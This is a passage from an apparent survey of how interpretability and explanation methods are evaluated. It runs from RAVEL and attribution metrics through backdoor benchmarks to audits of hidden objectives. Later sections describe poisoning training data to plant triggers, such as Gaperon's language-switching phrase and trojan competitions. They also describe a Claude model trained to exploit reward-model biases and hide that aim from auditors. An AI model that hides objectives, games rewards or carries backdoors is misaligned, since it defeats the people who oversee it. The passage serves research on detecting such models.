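Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, collected facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, the labels give its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. An interpretability method has to find a feature for one of these, say the continent. The experimenter then makes two kinds of check:

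- The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", but the continent feature takes the value it has in "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
- The model reads "People in Paris speak" with the same replacement. The answer should still be French.

The Cause score is the share of answers that change as they should, and the Iso score, for isolation, is the share that correctly stay the same. The overall score is their average, which is about 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo altogether also scores about 0.5, because its Cause is ideally 1 and its Iso 0. Only a more selective edit can score much higher. One version of the test uses cities that were not in the method's training data, and another uses new sentences.

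These labels are facts about the world, but a model may have learned something different. Huang and colleagues therefore focus on facts that the model gets right. Muratore and Mathis instead train their method on the model's own answers. On science questions, the resulting feature tracked those answers, including the wrong ones, better than a feature trained on the correct answers did.

*RAVEL*'s results on continents are its most useful for judging labels, because they compare how well a probe predicts a label with how much the probe's feature affects the model's answer. In Llama2-7B, a linear probe predicted the continent of a new city from layer 7 with 96 percent accuracy. But when Huang and colleagues swapped the part of the layer 16 activations that such a probe relies on, the answer changed as intended only 21 percent of the time. DAS, which learns from interventions, found a feature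 in the same layer that changed the answer as intended 86 percent of the time. Swapping the probe's feature left other facts unchanged 89 percent of the time, partly because it had so little effect. The 96 and 21 percent figures come from different layers, so the gap between them is not exact, but it is much too large to ignore. Someone with only the labels would have mistaken the probe's feature for the model's knowledge of continents.

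DAS had the opposite fault, since editing its continent feature often changed other facts too. Adding isolation to its training raised Iso for continents from 67 to 92 percent but lowered Cause from 86 to 69. Across all five entity types, this version had the best overall score on new entities, at 60.1 percent. Ordinary DAS scored 56.5, the probe 48.8, SAE latents 48.6 and a complete swap 40.5. The last three scored no better than would be expected from an edit that changes nothing.

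RAVEL therefore excludes features that the model doesn't use and features that carry several facts at once, both of which a label alone would accept. It doesn't identify which components look up the continent or how they do it. A parasite feature could also pass in principle, if it changed the answers about continents without changing the others.

The highest score a correct explanation could get is also unknown. Country and language were hard to separate with every supervised method, and so were latitude and longitude. The methods may have failed, or the model may not store these facts separately. A city's country determines its continent. If a model works out the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan inside the model should also change its continent to Asia, and RAVEL would count the true mechanism's behaviour as an error.

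Later results have narrowed the gap between methods. *MIB* includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities, and half of the prompts ask about the swapped fact. For continents in Gemma-2, DAS averaged 75 percent over the layers, a selection of ordinary neurons 66, SAE latents 64 and a complete swap 48. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) did better than DAS on continents by dividing the activation space into regions. It found the regions without labels but used labels to choose which regions to swap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in the part of *MIB* that includes RAVEL. Part of the improvement may come from the methods rather than the model, as happened when flexible maps succeeded on untrained Pythia models.

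## Highlighted inputs and written reasons

Human labels describe what an input contains, but people who use a model often want to know which parts of the input led to its answer. An attribution marks those parts, and a language model can also write down its reasons. Unless researchers have planted a trigger in known pixels, nobody knows which parts mattered, so researchers usually score both kinds of explanation by changing the input and observing the output.

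### Deleting and restoring the highlighted parts

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, collect the common scores for attributions. Let s(x) be the probability a model gives to its answer for input x, and let R be the highlighted part. Two scores are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

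High comprehensiveness means R was necessary for the answer. Low sufficiency means R is almost enough by itself. If a model is 70 percent sure that a film review is positive, and 40 percent sure once the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3. Deletion and insertion scores apply the same idea to a ranking of the input's parts. The deletion score is the average drop in confidence as the parts are removed in order of importance. The insertion score measures how quickly the answer returns as they are restored one by one to a blurred copy of the input.

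A review with parts deleted is unlike the training data, so a drop may only mean that the model handles fragments badly. Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) addresses this by deleting the top-ranked parts from all the training and test data, training a new model and measuring its loss of accuracy. The new model has been trained on fragments, but it is not the model under study. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), which builds on ROAR, relies on the premise that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. Even so, a retrained model can learn to use a part of the input that the original ignored.

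Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the scores depend on how a model treats fragments of an input. Their wrapper around a film-review classifier detects whether an input is a whole review, the highlighted words alone or a review without them. It sends whole reviews to the original classifier. It returns full confidence in the original answer for the highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in that answer for the review without them. The table gives comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which is at most 1.

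| Highlighted words chosen by | Original classifier | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Chance | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The wrapped classifier gave the same answers to whole reviews as the original, yet random words scored twice as high in it as the best method did in the original. The paper gives identical figures for random words on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error. Random words can score this high because the model's confidence on the actual review cancels out in the subtraction, leaving s(R alone) − s(x without R).

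The experiment shows that anyone who competes on these scores can raise them without improving an explanation. It is not evidence that published scores are inflated by this much, because ordinary classifiers contain no such detector.

### A pixel that carries the answer

Some methods jointly train a selector, which keeps a few parts of each input, and a second model, which predicts the answer from those parts. Suppose the selector keeps one background pixel on the left of every cat picture and one on the right of every dog picture. The second model can then be right every time, even though neither pixel shows any part of the animal, because the selector has already classified the animal and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

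In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this in practice. They let a method called L2X keep only one pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, and its second model still identified 96.0 percent of the digits. Each picture has 784 pixels, so the choice of pixel can convey up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and naming a digit takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. They also proved that if the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many parts as there are possible answers, a training objective that penalizes larger selections favours keeping at most one part.

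Their remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate evaluator trained on inputs in which each part is hidden at random with probability one half. The pattern of hidden parts then carries no information about the answer, so the evaluator has to learn from the visible values. The table shows how often each method's selections led to the right digit.

| Method | With its own second model | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
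| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, trains its selector against a predictor that learned from coin-flip masks, so some of its advantage on EVAL-X is built in. Two radiologists also ranked its selections best on 50 chest X-rays, with an average rank of 1.08 out of four. That evidence is more independent, but the radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, not whether the model had used them.

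The 11.4 percent also comes from an unfamiliar kind of input, because coin flips leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible and almost never just one. The conclusion about L2X still holds, since one pixel gives little information about which digit an image shows.

EVAL-X worked less well on a test with planted ground truth. Jethani and colleagues generated lists of eleven numbers in which the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others affect the answer. A correct explanation has to include the eleventh number, but a selector can leave it out because its choice among the others already reveals the sign. On one dataset, REAL-X always included the eleventh number and BASE-X included it only 35 percent of the time. Their accuracies under EVAL-X were still nearly the same, at 68.6 percent for REAL-X and 68.5 percent for BASE-X.

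ROAR does not protect against encoding, as Jethani and colleagues point out, because the retrained model is trained on the selector's masks and can learn the code. EVAL-X blocks codes based on position alone, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that get the best possible EVAL-X scores. An evaluator that uses only the highlighted values can still give encoding a high score. For example, if a film review contains both "great" and "dull", a selector that has already computed an answer can highlight whichever word matches it, and the evaluator will then predict the same answer regardless of what the selector based it on.

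In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition, under which an explanation encodes if it has predictive power beyond the values it displays. They express this as a conditional dependence. In the mixed review, the selector's choice of "great" reveals more about the answer than the word's presence does. By this definition, a high score for predicting the answer does not rule out encoding unless we also know how well the displayed values predict the answer by themselves. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations generated by a language model.

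### Does the model mention the word that changed its answer?

Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test for written reasons in 2023. The experimenter inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the answer changes, the model's explanation should mention the new word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and was asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model first answered, with near certainty, that the text left this open. When the building was described as "greyish", the model gave a 94 percent probability that the man was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned only the sweeping, so it failed the test.

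The score of this counterfactual test is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues turn this into a proof. They call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α even though whether its explanation mentions a word is statistically independent of whether the word changed the answer. Consider a model that answers at random and then repeats the input:

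1. Its explanation contains every inserted word, including all those that happened to coincide with a changed answer. The score is therefore 1.
2. Its answers are random, so the mention of a word carries no information about the word's effect.

The counterfactual test is therefore 1-gameable on any dataset.

The alternatives also take account of words that had no effect. The correlational counterfactual test, which the same researchers introduced in 2024, correlates mentions with the size of the shift in the model's probabilities. The newer phi-CCT correlates them with whether the answer changed, so it needs only the model's text. It accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the older correlational test, compared with 9 percent for the original counterfactual test. If mentions are independent of effects, both correlations tend to zero. (Repeating the input makes every mention equal to 1,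 so strictly the correlation is undefined.)

Correlations are also flawed because they depend on how often inserted words change the model's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80 percent of the inserted words that change its answer and 10 percent of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the phi-CCT is 0.70. If only 1.4 percent do, as was the case for Qwen on one dataset, it falls to 0.26. When so few insertions matter, the score depends mostly on how often the explanations mention words that had no effect, so brief explanations look more faithful.

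Siegel and colleagues' other new metric, F-AUROC, avoids this by using only the two rates, 80 and 10 percent in the example. They ask for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They then plot one rate against the other and measure the area under the curve. The example would score 0.85 however rare the effective words are, and explanations score 0.5 if they mention words independently of whether those words have an effect.

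Across 75 models, larger models within a family scored higher on all of these metrics. However, the tasks were common-sense questions, where a sensible reason is often also the real one. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may just be better at giving reasons a person would accept. The tests would be more informative on questions where a model is likely to give a sensible reason that isn't the real one.

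Their proofs rule out only strategies in which mentions carry no information. An explanation could still get full marks by listing the influential words without saying how they led to the answer. A sentence that calls a word irrelevant also counts as mentioning it. If the question already contains one sufficient reason, inserting a second changes nothing, so the test counts the second as unimportant even if the model uses it.

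### Pairs of explanations with a known winner

Zaman and Srivastava tested the metrics themselves, using edited copies of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. They measured diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which a metric scores the truer explanation higher. In the main experiments they made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations in advance to match. There were four tasks:

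- **Fact checking.** Both copies deny that Rihanna is a singer, one because it has the fact that she is a researcher and the other because it has the fact that she is a lawyer.
- **Analogy.** Both copies complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with "France". In one copy Paris is the capital, and in the other it is just a French city.
- **Object counting.** Both copies find two fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit, but one of them counts the countertop and leaves out the grape.
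- **Multi-hop reasoning.** The question requires several facts, and the copies differ in at least one of them.

The study compared seven metrics, including the counterfactual test, simulatability and CC-SHAP. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. The other four alter the reasoning a model writes before it answers and check whether the answer depends on it. The table summarises eight results for each metric, from four tasks and two models (Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B).

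| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, reasons after the answer | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP, reasons before the answer | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
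| Paraphrasing it | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The zeros largely reflect ties. A yes-or-no metric usually gives both explanations the same score, and only a strictly higher score counts as a win. On fact checking with Qwen, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.82 when the researchers measured the change in probability, but 0.01 when they recorded only whether the answer changed. The counterfactual test also had little chance of telling the explanations apart, since an explanation written in advance would hardly ever mention a randomly inserted word. Its zero does not mean that it scored the false explanations higher.

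The other results are still poor. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric and did significantly better than chance in five of eight cases, but it picked the truer explanation only about 55 percent of the time. The four metrics tested on larger versions of Qwen did not improve steadily with model size.

The highest scores are also the least trustworthy. CC-SHAP reached 0.90 and 0.94 on analogies with Gemma, but only 0.35 and 0.32 with Qwen. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by testing whether the supposedly true explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the false one. It nearly always was for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the model still relied on what it had learned about famous capitals. This check is indirect, since a familiar sentence can be predictable even if the model did not use it. If the edits failed, some of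 the "truer" explanations in the analogy task were false.

### One property or several?

The metrics might disagree because they measure faithfulness badly or because they measure different things, and some disagreements persist even without measurement error. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that accepts any graph with at least one edge. If it accepts a triangle, any single edge is sufficient for that answer, but none is necessary, because the other two remain when it is removed. Only an explanation that includes all three edges gets a necessity score above zero. A single edge would also be a smallest sufficient explanation for a classifier that accepts only graphs in which every node has an edge, so it does not show which rule the classifier follows.

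Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs, each on or off, and calculate sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity exactly. Infidelity is the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict how far the output falls if one input is switched off. The model's output is 20 when all inputs are on, and switching them off one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two inputs to which the attribution gives the highest values count as highlighted.

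| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each of the three scores. The first attribution predicts every single change perfectly, but its top two inputs produce an output of only 1 by themselves. More data or a better estimate would not remove this disagreement, because the scores test different claims.

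Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that researchers have not fully specified. To specify it, researchers have to decide what the explanation claims, which changed inputs to compare and how to combine the results. The example supports this conclusion for the scores that Shanklin and colleagues analyse. But their framework covers only scores based on a fixed model's outputs, so it excludes ROAR and any requirement that an explanation match the internal computation. People who require that match may disagree with them about what faithfulness is, not just about how to fill in the details.

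Differences between claims also can't explain all the failures. Some scores measure their intended property badly, such as one that rises when a wrapper recognises fragments, or one that rewards repeating the question.

When a score does measure a definite property, how the explanation will be used can help decide whether that property is the right one. Lenders in the United States must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors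 would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

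## Backdoors whose trigger is known

Researchers who plant a backdoor decide beforehand which part of an input will matter, because they train the network to respond to a trigger they choose.

The usual way is to poison the training data. To poison a picture x, researchers stamp a pattern Δ onto it through a mask M:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δ

The mask M is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, so only the pixels under the trigger change. Researchers then relabel the stamped picture with the response they want, such as "bullfrog", and mix it in with normal pictures. A few stamped pictures are enough. Casper and colleagues stamped one picture in 3,000 for each of their patch triggers and trained an existing classifier for two more passes through the data. Planting all their trojans lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 2.9 percentage points, and the smiley-face trigger produced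 the intended label on 95.8 percent of the pictures it was stamped on.

This procedure fixes the trigger and the response, but training determines the mechanism between them, including which layers detect the smiley face, which features represent it and how those features change the answer. Even the trigger is only roughly fixed, because the network may respond to some by-product of the pattern. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of their patches so that the network would not learn to react to sharp edges instead.

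### Does the heat map cover the patch?

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) ran the first systematic test of attribution methods using backdoors. They trained 36 image classifiers to respond to small patches, stamped the patches on test pictures, and drew a box around whatever each of seven methods highlighted. One score was overlap, the area shared by the box and the true patch divided by the total area they cover together. For another, the recovering rate, they replaced everything inside the box with pixels from the unstamped picture and counted how often the classifier went back to the correct label.

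The two scores, recovering rate and overlap, often disagreed. LIME had the best recovering rate in 14 of the 18 networks with several triggers, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it reveals the entire trigger region. But when the triggers differed in shape, its overlap was never above 0.18. If a box with that overlap contains the whole trigger, it covers more than five times the trigger's area. A box around the entire picture would do at least as well on the recovering rate, because replacing every pixel restores the original. But its overlap would be only 0.008 for a trigger of 20 by 20 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224.

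Scoring a map by its overlap with the trigger can penalize an accurate map. In one AlexNet example, a few trigger pixels outside a nearly perfect box were enough to keep the wrong label. The network evidently did not need the whole patch, so a map that highlighted only the part it needed would have received a lower overlap score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) assumes that a trigger makes the correct attribution clear, but this example shows that the assumption is only approximately true.

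Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images with patch triggers and measured how well each method's maps correlated with the patch's outline. As a control, they scored a simple edge detector, which does not use the network, in the same way. Five methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output, beat it consistently.

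Even a perfect attribution map would not show how a network processes the trigger, because networks that respond to the same patch can process it in different ways. Occlusion and LIME were among the best methods in these tests, and they use only the network's inputs and outputs, not its activations. A high score on these tests is therefore not evidence about the network's internal computation.

### Finding a trigger without examples

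An attribution method can highlight a trigger only in a picture that contains it, and someone checking a suspicious network may have no such picture. Casper and colleagues therefore devoted their main test to feature synthesis, which constructs images that push the network towards a chosen answer. They planted four triggers of each of three types:

| Type | Example | How often the triggers work |
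|---|---|---|
| Patch | A strawberry patch turns a red wolf into a goose | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin turns any picture into ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the scene turns any picture into a cicada | 31–43% |

They tested nine synthesis methods, two of them their own. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. People who saw all nine methods' images did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

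Some of the methods produced images that strongly activate the output neuron for the target class, and others did this for ten inner neurons that influence it. The images for the inner neurons were less useful to people. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks detect a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that single neurons add distracting features to the images.

No method worked for any of the four style triggers, even though three of them changed the classifier's answer at least 96 percent of the time, so evidently a strong association can still be hard to find.

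*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a follow-up contest with the same network. One entry, which refined a method from the original study, set a new record in the survey. People still could not find the style triggers, but together the two rounds produced methods that helped them find all the patches and natural features.

The contest also had four secret triggers, all natural features: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants could use any method to identify them. Two of the five entries got all four right, two got three and one got only the spoon. These results are better evidence than the survey because entrants had no list of options to choose from. But they show what people can do with the tools when they can also test their guesses on the network. One of the two perfect entries, TextCAVs, looked for concepts that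 affected the trojaned network's answer more than an ordinary classifier's, and an auditor may not have a clean network for this comparison.

### Inside a language-switching backdoor

Recent work has begun to identify the steps between trigger and response. Gaperon is a family of English and French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during training. If an English prompt ends with the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Three other Latin-sounding words make it continue in German.

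Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. They replaced the trigger's input vectors with noise, then restored one component's normal activations at a time and measured how much of the preference for French returned. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last position of the prompt, and no head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. The middle layers pass this information on, and the MLP in the last layer, which accounts for about 63 percent of the effect, turns it into a preference for French words.

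Probes trained to tell French from English labelled the text as English in much of the middle of the network, even while the signal was passing through those layers. Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French. That interpretation is shaky because they found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29. Still, the probes clearly failed to detect something the output depended on.

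The model doesn't require the exact trigger phrase. Five of the six possible orders of the three words work at least 96 percent of the time, and the fully reversed order works 70 percent of the time. Scrambling the tokens within and across words mostly destroys the effect. The developers knew which phrase they had planted, but the model learned a trigger closer to those three words in almost any order.

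Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for separate features behind these steps. They looked for latents that were active at the end of a triggered prompt but inactive on translation requests and ordinary training text, and scored each by F1. The translation requests matter because a latent for "write French now" would be active on them too. They then tested the best latents in two ways:

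- **Ablation.** Set the latents to zero on prompts with the trigger and measure how much less often the model switches language.
- **Steering.** Add one latent's direction on prompts without the trigger and measure how often the model switches anyway.

An SAE's reconstruction can disable a backdoor even when no latent is removed, so they counted an ablation only if the model still switched at least half the time with the reconstruction alone. The table shows the best results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, using SAEs trained on text with extra examples of the triggers. The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer.

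| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | Switches caused by steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contain latents that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only latents in the residual stream control the response. Someone who selected latents by F1 alone could not have told which ones control the response.

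The SAEs in the last layer produced a third kind of latent. The best one for French was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but only 19 percent of its activity occurred on those prompts, and it mostly promoted common French words. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential latents on 92 percent of prompts. But steering with it made the model produce French at most 3 percent of the time, and ablating it together with the two other candidates in that layer raised the rate of French from 71 to 77 percent. Antoun and colleagues interpret such latents as traces of a decision the model has already made. They conclude that the backdoor divides into features that detect the trigger, features that route its effect and features that reflect the chosen language.

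The division is plausible, but the comparison at layer 15 was bound to favour the residual stream. That layer comes after the heads in layers 3 to 7 have acted and 16 layers before the MLP that produces the French words. Antoun and colleagues did not train attention SAEs on the early layers or an MLP SAE on the last one, where control would be most likely. The 89 percent figure comes from the best of four SAEs, and the others steered at most 4 percent of prompts into French. Another SAE design had an equally good F1 for French at this layer but an ablation drop of only 6 points, so failure to control the backdoor may be due to the SAE rather than its location in the model.

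The F1 scores also don't measure whether a latent responds only to its trigger, because the comparison texts contain no invented Latin phrases. A latent that responded to any odd Latin at the end of an English prompt could score just as well. In the SAE with the best French result, the same latent best detects both triggers.

Auditors usually won't know the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without it. At layer 15, single latents from these SAEs steered 91 percent of prompts into French and 93 percent into German. This casts doubt on their suggestion that German steering failed elsewhere because the model had seen little German. But these SAEs suppressed the backdoor even with every latent intact, so removing latents could not show whether the trigger works through the same ones. An auditor using these SAEs would have found a way to switch the model's language but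 would not have learned that a secret phrase also switches it.

### A planted behaviour with borrowed parts

Researchers who plant a behaviour may assume that it has its own mechanism, which a good method should isolate. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested this assumption on Gaperon models of three sizes. They ranked attention heads by how much they carried the difference between the real trigger and invented Latin phrases of the same length. They also ranked the heads without triggers, using the difference between a text in the target language and the same text in English.

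The top ten heads in each ranking had three to six in common, far more than chance would produce. Ablating the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because French is close to a default for them, so the causal evidence for reuse is stronger for German.

A backdoor that makes the model write French has to reuse the components that already let it write French. It needs components of its own only to recognise the trigger words and connect them to the existing ones. Even recognition seems to be partly shared between triggers. In 13 of 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, Antoun and colleagues found latents that detect both triggers, but they found none in the smallest model.

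This makes it harder to use backdoors as ground truth for location. An answer key that lists the differences between the backdoored network and a copy trained without the backdoor may be incomplete. In Gaperon, such a list could omit the language heads, because a clean copy would need them as well. A method that correctly named those heads would then lose points, while one that found only the part that recognises the trigger could get full marks. The clean copy is still a good control for false positives, but the difference between two networks is not the mechanism of either. A defender also cannot always delete the mechanism safely, since ordinary language use may depend on the same parts.

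Gaperon's backdoors redirect an ability the model already had, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. Backdoors also seem to vary in how widely they spread across attention heads. In the models studied in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling the selective attention of a single head in a critical layer lowered the backdoors' success rate by 38 to 60 percentage points.

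### Passing the test without the explanation

A method can succeed on a backdoor test without explaining the backdoor. In the eight-option survey, participants could sometimes have chosen the right trigger by matching colours, since a green smear suggests the green star even if it doesn't look like a star. Giving all eight options similar colours and textures would remove that clue. A second control is to run the same synthesis method on a clean classifier and show its images to another group. If that group chooses the star just as often, the first group's success was not due to the backdoor.

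Some wrong guesses in the contest show why the clean classifier matters. The entry that found only the spoon named a barrel as the trigger for "drum" and boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag". A barrel resembles a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag, so a clean classifier might well respond to them too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar correction for text by excluding words that naturally go with the suspected response.

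A search can also find an input that produces the right response but isn't the trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received the target texts, along with the triggers for 20 of them as examples, and had to recover the other triggers. The winning team's inputs scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the target texts. But their similarity to the real triggers was 0.167, which is within the range for random sentences of the same general kind (0.14 to 0.17).

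The random sentences are the essential control, because without them 0.167 might look like partial success. Running the search on the model from before the backdoors were planted would show how many target texts a contestant can force without any backdoor. The planted triggers also need checking, because contestants who started a search from a real trigger could often find a better input nearby, especially in the practice models. When that happens, the planted phrase is only one of many inputs that work, and a method that returns another is still correct about the model's behaviour. An answer key for Gaperon should likewise accept the other word orders. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that the gap between forcing the output and finding the trigger grows with model size.

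Other methods detect that someone has tampered with a network without identifying the trigger or the response. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored networks. The classifier distinguished new clean networks from new backdoored ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 in five of six rounds of a US government programme, without running the networks on any input.

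One variant sorted the weights of each layer by size first. Sorting erases the information about which neurons each weight connects, so the sorted weights can't describe a mechanism. The variant still scored 0.96 or more in three rounds, and on some networks trained from scratch it did much better than the unsorted version. Visualisations can have a similar limitation. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) found that visualisations could reveal starkly abnormal networks but often failed to identify the inputs that caused the abnormal behaviour.

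One control for detectors of this kind is to test them on new triggers. In the sixth round, where the test networks had different triggers and came from a different distribution, Huster and colleagues' classifier fell to 0.52, about the level of guessing. The only entry above 0.8 used a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger. But new triggers alone do not always expose the problem. In a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, the sorted version was trained on networks with one trigger and scored 0.83 to 1.00 on networks with another. A stricter control would also tamper with the clean networks, for example by training them on the same number of stamped pictures with the correct labels. A detector that flags those networks too is responding to the stamped data or the extra training rather than the backdoor.

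## Language models trained to hide a rule or a behaviour

An auditor checking a language model before release usually worries that it has some bad habit or aim that nobody has noticed, but has no trigger to look for. To test tools for this job, researchers train a model, called a model organism, to behave in an unwanted way and not to admit it. An investigator, either a team of people or an AI agent, then examines the model and reports what it seems to be hiding, and the researchers grade the report.

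The ground truth is a description of the rule or behaviour. To learn whether a tool helped, researchers need a black-box baseline, in which the same investigator studies the same model using only its inputs and outputs. Without this baseline, researchers can credit a tool with finding something that the investigator would have learned from ordinary conversation with the model.

### The investigators' tools

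Researchers train these models to hide the rule or behaviour when answering as an assistant, and most black-box tools are designed to get around that role. Prefilling supplies the first words of the answer, such as "my real goal is to", and lets the model continue. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no conversation.

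White-box tools read or change the activations:

- The logit lens takes the activations at a middle layer and applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer. The result is a list of the words the model would predict if it stopped there.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the latents that are active on a text, each with a short description.
- Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, and the investigator reads the altered answers. Researchers usually compute v as the difference between the activations on two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer.
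- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about activations that it receives as input.
- Gradient attribution measures how strongly an output responds to tiny changes in the vector of each input token.

Gradient attribution needs a particular output to explain, such as "yes" rather than "no". An investigator can use the other methods without any idea of what the model is hiding.

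### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. It also began to exploit the other five, and new ones described in its prompt, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just 47 habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal this aim when questioned.

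They define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including new ones. They don't require the model to represent the objective internally, so the ground truth is a fact about the model's behaviour.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing anything about its training. To succeed, a team had to attribute one odd behaviour (ending poems with a verse about the poem itself) to reward models' preferences, and identify more than 90 percent of those preferences. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about these preferences.

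| Team | Access | Hours of work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, SAEs, training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, SAEs, training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | not found in 14+ | 70+ |

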